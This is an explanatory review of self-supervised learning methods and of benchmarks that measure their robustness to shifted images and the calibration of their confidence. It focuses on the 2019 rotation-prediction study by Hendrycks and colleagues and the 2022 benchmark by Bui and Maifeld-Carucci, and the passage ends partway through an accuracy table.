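# Benchmarks for uncertainty and robustness in self-supervised learning

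## What is tested: self-supervised models, shifted data and measures of confidence

Self-supervised learning trains a machine-learning model on data that nobody has labelled. The training program makes a task out of the data. For example, it rotates a photograph and has the model predict the angle, or it blanks out part of the photograph and has the model fill the gap. The program records the angle, so nobody has to supply the answer. Labels written by people are slow and expensive to collect, and in medicine only specialists can write them. Developers therefore often train on a large unlabelled collection and keep their few labelled examples for the task they care about.

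Researchers usually judge self-supervised models by their accuracy on test images much like the training images. This doesn't show how robust a model is or how well it estimates its own uncertainty. A model may lose much of its accuracy on images from another camera, or assign 99% probability to answers that are right only 70% of the time. Bui and Maifeld-Carucci (2022), in *Benchmark for Uncertainty & Robustness in Self-Supervised Learning*, give the example of cancer imaging, where labels are scarce and patients and cameras differ between hospitals. A benchmark fixes the training data, the test data and the scores, so researchers can compare models on equal terms.

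### Four ways to make a task out of images

Rotation prediction belongs to the family of hand-made tasks, which people devise in the hope that solving them takes real knowledge of what images show. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, turned every training image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trained a network to tell the four versions apart. If $X^y$ is the image turned by angle $y$, and $F^y$ is the probability that the network gives to that angle, the loss for one image is

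$$-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{y} \log F^{y}(X^{y})$$

and it falls as the network puts more probability on the right angle. People mostly photograph things the right way up. To name the angle, Gidaris and colleagues argue, a network has to find the main object, recognise what kind of thing it is and compare its pose with the usual one. (Round objects defeat the task.) A program can make quarter turns by flipping and transposing the grid of pixels, so the turned image carries no resampling marks that would give the answer away.

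They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A network whose first two blocks of layers had learned only from rotations, with a third block trained on labels, reached 91.16% accuracy. The same network reached 92.80% when trained on labels throughout, and 72.50% when its early blocks were random and frozen. The useful features were in the middle of the network. In a five-block version, a classifier reading the output of the second block scored 89.76% and one reading the last block scored 50.37%, presumably because the last layers had specialised in recognising rotation angles.

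Contrastive learning replaces the hand-made question with a matching problem. In SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, the program makes two distorted copies of each image by random cropping, colour distortion and blur. A batch of $N$ images thus gives $2N$ copies. The network turns each copy into a vector $z$, and for copy $i$ it must pick out its partner $j$ among all the others:

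$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how heavily the most similar wrong candidates count. The choice of distortions determines what the network learns. Two crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, so a network trained with cropping alone can match copies by colour and ignore the objects. Chen and colleagues added strong colour distortion to prevent this.

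Masked reconstruction hides part of the input and trains the network to restore it. The masked autoencoder (MAE), described by He, Chen and colleagues (2021) in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, divides each image into a grid of patches and removes 75% of them at random. An encoder processes the remaining patches. A small decoder then takes the encoder's output, with placeholders for the missing patches, and predicts their pixel values. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches only. After training, only the encoder is kept. The share of hidden patches has to be high because neighbouring patches are so similar that a network could fill small gaps by extending lines and textures. BERT, a language model trained in a similar way, typically has only 15% of its input hidden.

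In self-distillation a network learns to match a slowly changing copy of itself. The best-known example is DINO, from Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. A "student" network processes large and small crops of an image, a "teacher" network of the same design processes only the large ones, and training pushes the student's output towards the teacher's output for a different crop. No gradient reaches the teacher. Its weights $\theta_t$ follow the student's weights $\theta_s$ as a moving average,

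$$\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s,$$

with $\lambda$ rising from 0.996 to 1 during training. There is an obvious way to cheat, which is for both networks to give the same output for every image. DINO blocks it by subtracting a running average from the teacher's outputs, so that no single output dominates, and by sharpening them, so that they do not all become equal.

### Where the labels come in

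These tasks don't teach a network to assign labels, so developers combine them with labelled training in one of two ways. In auxiliary training, one network with two output layers learns the labelled task and the self-supervised task together. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, added half the rotation loss to the ordinary classification loss, which made a classifier more resistant to image corruption. In pre-training, the network learns the self-supervised task first and the labelled task afterwards. Bui and Maifeld-Carucci use auxiliary training for images and pre-training for text.

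The effect of self-supervision is easier to isolate with auxiliary training, because a researcher can train the same network on the same labels with and without the extra loss and attribute the difference in results to that loss. Published pre-trained networks often also differ from the supervised baseline in architecture, training length and amount of data, and separating these effects requires a controlled experiment.

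A pre-trained network also needs a procedure that turns its output into class predictions. Caron and colleagues describe three:

- For a linear probe, the researcher freezes the network and trains a linear classifier on its embeddings, the vectors with which it represents images.
- A nearest-neighbour test trains nothing further. The program stores the embeddings of the labelled training images, finds those closest to a test image and lets them vote on its class. Caron and colleagues found that 20 neighbours worked best in most of their runs.
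- Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and continues training them on the labelled task.

The ranking of two models can depend on the evaluation procedure. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, DINO scored 78.2% with a linear probe and MAE scored 68.0%, in figures that *Stare at What You See* (2022) compiled from the original papers. After fine-tuning, MAE led by 83.6% to 82.8% in He and colleagues' figures for networks of the same base size. These numbers come from different training recipes, so the gaps are approximate, but He and colleagues saw the same reversal in a larger network, where a contrastive model beat MAE under a linear probe but fell behind once they retrained one or more of the network's blocks. Retraining a single block raised MAE's accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%. They call linear-probe and fine-tuning results "largely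 uncorrelated" and conclude that MAE's features are strong but hard to separate with a linear classifier.

Results from fine-tuning and linear probes also depend on the settings used. Caron and colleagues saw large swings in accuracy when they changed the learning rate, so they added the nearest-neighbour test. Measures of confidence depend on the classifier too, because the probabilities come from the classifier and not from the embedding. A calibration score for a "self-supervised model" therefore describes the encoder and its classifier together, and a different classifier on the same encoder may well score differently.

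### Shifted inputs, new classes and two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on CIFAR-10 and then tests it on a blurred photograph of a horse. The photograph looks unlike the training data, but "horse" is still the right label and is one of the ten classes. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the right label for a given input does not. If $p_s$ is the training distribution and $p_t$ is the test distribution, then $p_t(x) \neq p_s(x)$ while $p_t(y \mid x) = p_s(y \mid x)$. If the developer instead shows the classifier a photograph of a house number, none of the ten classes is right, and the best possible response is low confidence.

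Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested both situations in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* and scored them separately. They could measure accuracy and calibration on a blurred horse, but only confidence on house numbers, which have no correct label among the ten classes. The literature calls both kinds of input "out-of-distribution" (OOD), which causes much confusion. OOD generalisation means staying accurate on the blurred horse, while OOD detection means telling the house number from the horses, and a method that does well at one may do badly at the other. In a preliminary experiment on handwritten digits, Ovadia and colleagues found that most methods gave high-confidence answers on images from an entirely different dataset.

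Uncertainty can also be divided by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the input itself. A picture may be so dark that it could show a cat or a dog, and more training pictures would not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of observations, as when the training set has no pictures of an unusual breed of dog. It shrinks as the developer collects more data, so only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to collect more. A single predicted probability mixes the two kinds, as do most confidence scores, and Bui and Maifeld-Carucci note that they are hard to separate in a neural network's output.

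### Test images: corrupted, newly collected and redrawn

ImageNet-C is the standard set for corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took ImageNet's validation photographs and damaged them by program in 15 ways:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
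- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type of corruption comes in five strengths, which makes 75 versions of the test set. CIFAR-10-C applies the same treatment to the CIFAR-10 test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied one extra corruption per category, which papers do not always include. Hendrycks and colleagues averaged over 19 types on CIFAR-10-C and Ovadia and colleagues over 16, so averages from different papers are not always comparable. The assumption behind covariate shift becomes less plausible at the highest strengths, because the benchmark keeps the original label even where little of the object remains visible.

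Researchers are meant to use these images for testing only. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions but allow other distortions and standard augmentation (random cropping and flipping). This rule is harder to apply to self-supervised learning, because SimCLR and DINO routinely train on blurred and recoloured images, and ImageNet-C contains four kinds of blur as well as changes of brightness and contrast. A contrastive model that beats a supervised baseline on ImageNet-C may owe part of its lead to those training distortions, unless the baseline was trained with them too. This is less of a concern for MAE, which He and colleagues trained with only cropping and flipping.

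The quality of a robustness estimate also depends a lot on which corruptions the benchmark includes, according to *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021). Two corruptions overlap when networks that resist one also tend to resist the other, so a benchmark full of overlapping corruptions in effect counts one ability several times.

Other test sets contain images that nobody damaged by program. CIFAR-10.1 consists of new photographs for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, taken from the larger TinyImages collection and chosen to resemble the original test set as closely as possible. It exists in a version with 2,021 images (v4) and a version with 2,000 images in exactly balanced classes (v6). Bui and Maifeld-Carucci illustrate it with a drawing of a horse, which does not fit their own description of the set as real-world images. Drawings do appear in two of the ImageNet variants:

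- ImageNet-A holds natural photographs that a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, had misclassified. It covers 200 of the ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-R holds renditions of objects from 200 classes, among them paintings, cartoons, sculptures and toys.
- ImageNet-Sketch holds black-and-white sketches for all 1,000 classes.

Comparisons on ImageNet-A need some care because its makers selected images that ResNet-50 networks misclassified. A ResNet-50 therefore does badly on them by construction, and a network of another design has an advantage that may not come from its training method. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch lack much of the texture and colour of photographs, so they favour models that have learned shapes.

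### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, and a plain average would let the hardest dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at strength $s$. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

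and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over the 15 types, stated as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

A network can get a good mCE just by being a better classifier. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, which means its error on corrupted images averages about 77% of AlexNet's. On clean images its error is 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, or about 55% as much, so its relative advantage is smaller on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. By that measure they found no real progress from AlexNet to ResNet. A claim that a training method improves robustness should thus come with the clean accuracy of both models. Many studies on CIFAR-10-C skip the division and report average accuracy over corruptions, which is easier to read but gives the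 hard corruptions more influence.

### Scores for confidence

A classifier gives each class a probability, and its confidence is the probability of the class it chooses. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks instead at the probability of the true label $y_n$ for each of $N$ test inputs $x_n$:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n \mid x_n)$$

A true label given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the NLL, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. NLL is a proper scoring rule, meaning a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. Ovadia and colleagues note that it can overemphasise very small probabilities, so a few confident mistakes may decide the result.

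Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy directly. The researcher sorts the $N$ predictions into groups $B_1, \dots, B_S$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and weights each gap by the size of the group:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_s)-\mathrm{conf}(B_s)\bigr|$$

In an example with ten predictions, five have confidence 0.9 and five have confidence 0.6. Three in each group are right, so accuracy is 0.6 in both, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first group and 0 in the second. Each group holds half the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

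A useless model can have a perfect ECE. If a ten-class model assigns every class a probability of 0.1 for every image, then on a test set with equal classes it is right 10% of the time, its confidence is always 0.1, and its ECE is 0. More generally, Ovadia and colleagues point out that a model that ignores the input and always predicts the overall frequency of each class is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. ECE therefore has to be reported with accuracy. A model that assigns 0.9 to its predicted class, spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other nine, and is right 90% of the time also has an ECE of 0. NLL is worse for the constant model, at 2.30 compared with about 0.54.

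ECE also depends on how the predictions are grouped. If all five predictions at 0.6 in the example were right, the two groups would have gaps of 0.3 and 0.4 in opposite directions, and ECE would be 0.35. With all ten predictions in a single group, average confidence would be 0.75, accuracy 0.8 and ECE only 0.05. ECE falls because overconfidence in one half cancels underconfidence in the other. Narrower groups avoid this cancelling but hold fewer predictions, so their accuracy is a noisier estimate. Groups with equal numbers of predictions keep that noise roughly even. Small differences in ECE between papers that grouped their predictions differently mean little.

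For OOD detection the usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It needs a number $u$ for each input that ought to be higher for unfamiliar images; one minus the confidence is a common choice. With $m$ unfamiliar images and $n$ familiar ones,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[u_i > u_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[u_i = u_j]\Bigr)$$

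where $i$ runs over the unfamiliar images, $j$ over the familiar ones, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If two familiar images get confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones 0.7 and 0.3, three of the four pairs are in the right order and AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Halving every score would leave it unchanged but could make calibration much worse, so a model can be good at detecting unusual inputs even when its probabilities are wrong. The same formula works for other pairs of groups. Recall@1 AUROC, for example, compares correct with incorrect nearest-neighbour matches.

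### The template from supervised learning

Most of these tests and measures were developed on networks trained with labels. Ovadia and colleagues compared several ways of improving such networks' probabilities, including temperature scaling, which rescales a finished network's outputs to match held-out data, and ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained networks. They tested the methods on image, text and advertising data, using all five strengths of each corruption for the images.

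Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the shift grew. Temperature scaling gave well-calibrated predictions on ordinary test data but lost much of that advantage under strong shift. Ensembles held up best on most measures, and about five networks were enough for most of the gain. Good calibration on familiar data did not usually carry over to shifted data, so a benchmark for self-supervised models has to measure calibration on shifted data too.

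*Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of study into maintained software, with 83 ready-made experiments covering 19 methods and nine tasks. Its ImageNet experiments report accuracy and ECE on the ordinary test images and on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set. The accompanying announcement, *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* (Nado and Tran, 2021), presents the library as a successor to several earlier benchmarks, including that of Ovadia and colleagues. Nado and Tran stress careful tuning because later re-examinations have often found that a simple, well-tuned method beats a more elaborate one. Bui and Maifeld-Carucci adopted the same layout, reporting accuracy and calibration side by side on original and shifted data, but they varied the self-supervised task, whereas the earlier benchmarks had varied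 the method for estimating uncertainty.

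## Rotation prediction as an added training task: the 2019 tests by Hendrycks and colleagues

Before 2019, researchers mostly judged self-supervised learning by how close it came to the accuracy of training with labels. Adding a self-supervised task barely changed accuracy when every training image already had a label, but Hendrycks and colleagues argued that accuracy on ordinary test images did not show the benefit. When they added rotation prediction to supervised training, the networks were more robust to damaged images and wrong labels, and better at detecting unfamiliar images. They proposed robustness and uncertainty as "new axes of evaluation" for self-supervised methods, an idea that Bui and Maifeld-Carucci later turned into a benchmark.

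### The combined loss

The second output layer of the network, the rotation head, takes the same vector from the last hidden layer as the class output and gives a probability for each of the four angles. For an image $x$ with label $y$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = -\log p(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r}-\log p_{\text{rot}}(r \mid R_r(x))$$

where $R_r(x)$ is the image turned by angle $r$, and $\lambda = 0.5$ is the weight on the rotation loss of Gidaris and colleagues. The rotation head plays no part in choosing a class, so any gain in classification has to come through the layers that the two tasks share.

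Hendrycks and colleagues expected rotation prediction to help because it requires attention to shape. A classifier can recognise a zebra by its stripes, but the stripes alone don't show whether the zebra is upside down. A network that has also learned the animal's outline can still use it when noise or blur spoils the texture. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test whether their networks relied more on shape. Reviewers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) asked what was special about rotation and whether other self-supervised tasks would work as well. One still found the reason unclear after reading the reply.

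### Corrupted and adversarial images

For the corruption test, Hendrycks and colleagues trained the same convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with and without the rotation loss. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 72.3% to 76.9% with the rotation loss. The largest gains were on Gaussian noise (11.6 points) and glass blur (11.4 points). JPEG compression was the only corruption on which accuracy fell, and the drop was slight.

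Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 94.7% to 95.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as no real change, but in relative terms the network improved almost as much on clean images as on corrupted ones. The error rate fell by about 15% on clean images (from 5.3% to 4.5%) and by about 17% on corrupted ones (from 27.7% to 23.1%). The gap between clean and corrupted accuracy narrowed from 22.4 to 18.6 percentage points.

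The added variety from rotated images does not by itself explain the gain. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained the ordinary classifier on rotated images without having it predict the angle, its accuracy on corrupted images fell to 63.7%. However, this control also made the classifier's task harder, because it had to name objects in any orientation. The gain may also not carry over to other set-ups, since Bui and Maifeld-Carucci later found that rotation training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

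An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered slightly to make the network fail. In these tests the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), works in small steps. At each step the program computes which change would raise the classification loss, makes that change, and trims the result back to the permitted range. The ordinary classifier got every attacked image wrong. The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, and Hendrycks and colleagues added the rotation loss to it:

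| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 84.2% | 44.8% |
| Adversarial with rotation loss | 83.5% | 50.4% |

Accuracy under attack was the same with 20 and 100 attack steps, so a longer attack would probably not have removed the gain. Some defences only appear to work because they make the gradients useless to the attacker, so the researchers also tried an attack that needs no gradients. It did not expose this weakness.

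Rotation prediction helped much less on top of a better defence, adding only 1.22 points to TRADES, a refinement of adversarial training. By Hendrycks and colleagues' figures, TRADES alone reaches about 51.4%, slightly more than adversarial training with rotation prediction.

### Wrong training labels

The third robustness test corrupted the training labels and left the images unchanged. At corruption strength $s$, each label was replaced with probability $s$ by one drawn at random from all the classes. Hendrycks and colleagues trained at 11 strengths from 0 to 1, tested on correctly labelled images and averaged the error. Adding rotation prediction lowered this average from 27.4% to 21.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.6% to 47.4% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

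They also combined rotation prediction with Gold Loss Correction, a method that uses a small set of verified labels to estimate how often each class has been mistaken for another. With 5% of the labels verified, adding rotation prediction cut the average error on CIFAR-10 from 14.6% to 10.5%. Doubling the verified labels to 10% without rotation prediction reduced the error less, to 11.6%.

However, this test changed the training schedule as well as adding the rotation loss. The networks first trained on rotation alone for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and then on the combined loss for 40. Long training on labels lets a network memorise the wrong ones, as the researchers note, so part of the gain may come from the short labelled phase. The short phase also raised error when the labels were correct, by 1.3 points over normal training on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 points on CIFAR-100.

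### Detecting images from outside the ten classes

For OOD detection, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with the rotation loss and tested it on images from eight other sources. The detection score has two parts:

$$u(x) = -\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl[U \,\|\, p(y \mid x)\bigr] + \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r} -\log p_{\text{rot}}(r \mid R_r(x))$$

The first part measures how far the class probabilities are from $U$, which gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, the divergence is

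$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl[U \,\|\, p(y \mid x)\bigr] = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{c=1}^{10} \log\frac{0.1}{p(c \mid x)}$$

The first part of the score is 0 when the classifier gives every class the same probability, and it grows as the classifier becomes more confident. Confidence suggests a familiar image, so this part needs a minus sign if the score is to be high for unfamiliar images. The paper prints a plus sign, presumably by mistake. The second part is the rotation loss averaged over all four rotations of the image, which is higher when the network is worse at identifying the rotations.

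Suppose the classifier assigns a photograph of a horse a probability of 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, and assigns 0.95 to the correct angle for each rotation. The divergence is 1.85 and the rotation loss is 0.05, so the score is −1.80. If the classifier assigns equal probabilities to all classes and all angles for a photograph of gravel, the divergence is 0 and the rotation loss is 1.39, so the score is 1.39.

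The baseline used an ordinary classifier's confidence to measure how familiar an image was. The false-alarm columns show the share of CIFAR-10 images that a detector wrongly flags as unfamiliar when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images.

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, rotation | False alarms, baseline | False alarms, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96.3 | 99.0 | 8.1% | 1.2% |
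| Two-valued (Rademacher) noise | 97.5 | 99.1 | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| Computer-made blobs | 94.6 | 98.9 | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| Textures | 87.9 | 97.4 | 45.4% | 8.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 91.9 | 98.9 | 25.7% | 2.7% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 87.7 | 92.2 | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 88.5 | 93.2 | 39.5% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2 | 90.9 | 45.9% | 44.9% |
| Mean | 91.4 | 96.2 | 28.7% | 16.0% |

CIFAR-100 is the hardest case because its images are the same kind as CIFAR-10's but show different objects. AUROC rose by 3.7 points there, and the false-alarm rate barely changed. The large improvements were on textures and house numbers, which are much easier for a person to tell from animals and vehicles. This table only modestly supports the paper's claim that self-supervision greatly helps with difficult, similar-looking outliers.

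The experiment also changed both the training and the score. Without a result for the rotation-trained network scored on its class probabilities alone, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better shared layers and how much from the extra term in the score. The training loss printed for this test also lacks the factors of ½ and ¼. If the printed loss is correct, each rotation would have eight times the weight it had in the robustness tests.

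A reviewer for NeurIPS objected that the title mentioned uncertainty but the experiments tested outlier detection. This seems right, because AUROC does not measure calibration and Hendrycks and colleagues reported no score that does. They also did not test natural shifts, such as new photographs or drawings of the same classes. Their networks had at most a short phase of rotation pre-training on the small CIFAR images, so the results may not hold for the large networks, pre-trained by others, that developers now often start from.

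### Training on a single class

The stronger evidence on similar-looking outliers comes from one-class detection, where the detector learns from normal examples alone. A factory, for example, may have thousands of photographs of sound products but few of defective ones. On CIFAR-10, a researcher trains a model on one class, such as horses, tests whether it can tell new horses from the other nine classes, and repeats this for every class. The result is the mean of the ten AUROC values.

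With a single class there are no class probabilities to use. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore trained a network only to recognise how the program had transformed each image. The program turned it by one of four angles and shifted it by −8, 0 or 8 pixels in each direction, which makes 36 versions. Three output layers predicted the angle $r$, the vertical shift $s$ and the horizontal shift $t$. If $G_{r,s,t}(x)$ is the transformed image, its familiarity is

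$$\sum_{r,s,t} \Bigl[ p_{\text{rot}}(r \mid G_{r,s,t}(x)) + p_{\text{vert}}(s \mid G_{r,s,t}(x)) + p_{\text{horiz}}(t \mid G_{r,s,t}(x)) \Bigr]$$

and a low sum marks an outlier. A network trained on horses should be good at telling how a horse has been turned or shifted and less sure about a truck.

This detector reached a mean AUROC of 90.1 on CIFAR-10. Rotation without the shifts reached 83.3, and Deep SVDD, a method designed for one-class detection, reached 64.8. Results varied by class, from 77.5 for aeroplanes to 96.9 for cars. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) re-ran the method with another network and got 89.8, so the result seems reproducible. Two other self-supervised methods, Deep InfoMax and Invariant Information Clustering, scored only 57.9 and 67.4, which partly answers the reviewers' question about other tasks and suggests that the choice of task matters a great deal.

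Hendrycks and colleagues repeated the test on 30 ImageNet classes. Rotation alone gave a mean of 65.3. The mean rose to 85.7 when they added shifts, a self-attention module (which helps the network compare distant parts of the image) and a further task of detecting whether the image had been resized.

### Whether the supervised comparison was fair

In both tests the self-supervised detector beat a "fully supervised" one, by 90.1 to 87.3 on CIFAR-10 and by 85.7 to 56.1 on ImageNet. The paper presents this as evidence that self-supervision can surpass supervision. The supervised detector was a classifier trained to separate the one normal class from a large collection of other images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced this technique in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. The outliers came from the web collection 80 Million Tiny Images for CIFAR-10 and from a larger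 version of ImageNet for the 30-class ImageNet test, excluding each benchmark's own images. The supervised detector had far more training data than the self-supervised one, so its ImageNet score of 56.1, barely above chance, is surprising.

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, repeated the supervised part with the same normal classes and the same sources of outliers:

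| Detector | CIFAR-10 | 30 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, 2019 | 90.1 | 85.7 |
| Supervised, 2019 | 87.3 | 56.1 |
| Supervised, 2022, same type of loss | 95.8 | 97.5 |
| Supervised, 2022, standard loss | 96.1 | 97.7 |

They could not explain the difference because the code for the 2019 experiment was not public. Whatever the cause, the 2019 baseline was much weaker than the technique allows, so the claim that self-supervision beat supervision does not hold up. The ImageNet comparison was uneven in another way, since the self-supervised network had the self-attention module and the paper mentions no such addition for the supervised one.

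The 90.1 is still a good result for a detector trained without outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues added outliers, their method reached 95.6, about the same as the plain classifier of 2022. Rotation therefore seems to add little once suitable outliers are available. Liznerski and colleagues found that a plain classifier could beat the best earlier results on the ImageNet classes with only about 256 random outlier images.

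Suitable outliers are not always available, however. Random photographs work well on these benchmarks because the test anomalies are also everyday photographs. On MVTec-AD, a collection of images of factory products with small defects, the plain classifier of Liznerski and colleagues scored only about 66. Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification*, reached 86.3 on the same images with rotation features and no outliers. The two set-ups differ in other ways, notably that Sohn's group examined small patches of each image, but a self-supervised task on the normal images looks like the better starting point for detecting subtle defects.

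### Later one-class detectors

Sohn and colleagues detected unfamiliar images more accurately without using the rotation head's predictions. They trained a network to predict rotations, discarded the head and measured how densely the training images' embeddings lay around a test image's embedding. With the same features, this raised the mean AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 86.8 to 89.3, and adding layers between the features and the rotation head raised it to 91.3.

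The difference was much larger on photographs of faces, where the detector was trained on faces without glasses and had to flag faces with them. The rotation head scored 51.4, close to chance, presumably because glasses don't make it harder to tell which way up a face is. Scoring by density in the same features gave 77.4. A rotation-based score can therefore do little better than chance when the anomaly leaves the orientation obvious, even though the features contain useful information.

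Ordinary contrastive learning has a different weakness. It spreads the embeddings of the training images evenly, so almost any outlier lands near one of them. Sohn and colleagues reduced this problem by treating rotated copies of an image as separate images, which raised the CIFAR-10 result from 89.0 to 92.5. Tack and colleagues used rotated copies in much the same way and kept rotation prediction as an extra task. They reached 94.3 on CIFAR-10 and 91.6 on the 30 ImageNet classes, again without training on outliers.

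Large pre-trained networks score higher still. Liznerski and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, and compared each test image with the phrases "a photo of a horse" and "a photo of something". This method scored 98.5 on CIFAR-10 without any training on it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MOODv2*, reached 98.2 with a network pre-trained by masked reconstruction but also fine-tuned on ImageNet labels. Neither result is comparable with the 90.1 of 2019, because the pre-training data may well include many pictures of the "unfamiliar" classes. Liznerski and colleagues question whether such tests are sound, although they cite evidence that overlap made little difference to CLIP's results on other tasks.

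Researchers still use the one-class CIFAR-10 test, for instance in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026). Recent scores leave little room for improvement. *Deep Convolutional Large-Margin $\ell_p$-SVDD for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 97.7 to 98.4 for a detector that also trained on some labelled anomalies.

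## Four image tasks and two language models: the 2022 benchmark by Bui and Maifeld-Carucci

In 2019 Hendrycks and colleagues tested mainly rotation prediction and reported no calibration score. In 2022 Bui and Maifeld-Carucci trained image classifiers with four auxiliary tasks and measured accuracy, negative log-likelihood (NLL) and expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary and shifted images. They also compared two pre-trained language models using the same measures. On photographs, three of the four tasks raised accuracy on ordinary test images, but on corrupted handwritten digits all four lowered it. Rotation prediction, which had helped with corrupted photographs in 2019, hurt performance in the 2022 benchmark.

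### The four tasks

Context prediction and jigsaw prediction both start by cutting the image into a three-by-three grid of patches. Bui and Maifeld-Carucci used images 33 pixels wide for these tasks, so each patch measures 11 by 11 pixels.

In context prediction, the program picks a patch and one of its eight neighbours, and the network predicts where the neighbour lies. A network that has learned what horses look like should place a patch with hooves below a patch with a belly. The published settings contain nine position labels for the eight neighbours, so it is unclear exactly what the network had to predict.

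In jigsaw prediction, the program shuffles all nine patches and the network predicts their order. Nine patches have 362,880 possible orders, far too many for a classifier to treat as separate classes, so the program uses only 30. These are chosen to have a large Hamming distance between them, which is the number of positions at which two orders have different patches. Orders that differ in almost every position are easier to tell apart than orders that differ by one swap, where only two patches distinguish them.

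Rotation prediction works as in the 2019 study, except that the program turns images in steps of 45 degrees, which gives eight angles. In geometric-transformation prediction, the program may rotate, shear, scale or shift the image, or combine several of these, and the network predicts which were applied.

Training again adds the self-supervised loss to the classification loss, but with a weight of 0.1 instead of the 0.5 that Hendrycks and colleagues used for rotation.

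### Accuracy

Bui and Maifeld-Carucci used LeNet5, an early and very small convolutional network, for MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10 they used Wide ResNet 28-10, a far larger network with 28 layers. They trained every combination ten times with different random seeds and averaged the scores. Each time they set aside a random fifth of the training images and kept the version of the network that was most accurate on them. This left 40,000 CIFAR-10 images for training, and each network went through them about 250 times.

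Bui and Maifeld-Carucci tested the networks on the ordinary test images and on three shifted sets. MNIST-C applies 15 corruptions to the MNIST test digits. Their CIFAR-10-C set uses 19 corruptions at five strengths, and their CIFAR-10.1 figures are averages over that dataset's two versions. The supervised baseline is the same network trained on labels alone.

| Accuracy (%) | Baseline | Context | Rotation | Geometric | Jigsaw |
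|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.87 | 99.02 | 98.83 | 99.01 | 98.86 |
| MNIST-C | 77.64 | 71.76 | 69.28 | 72.33 | 71.36 |
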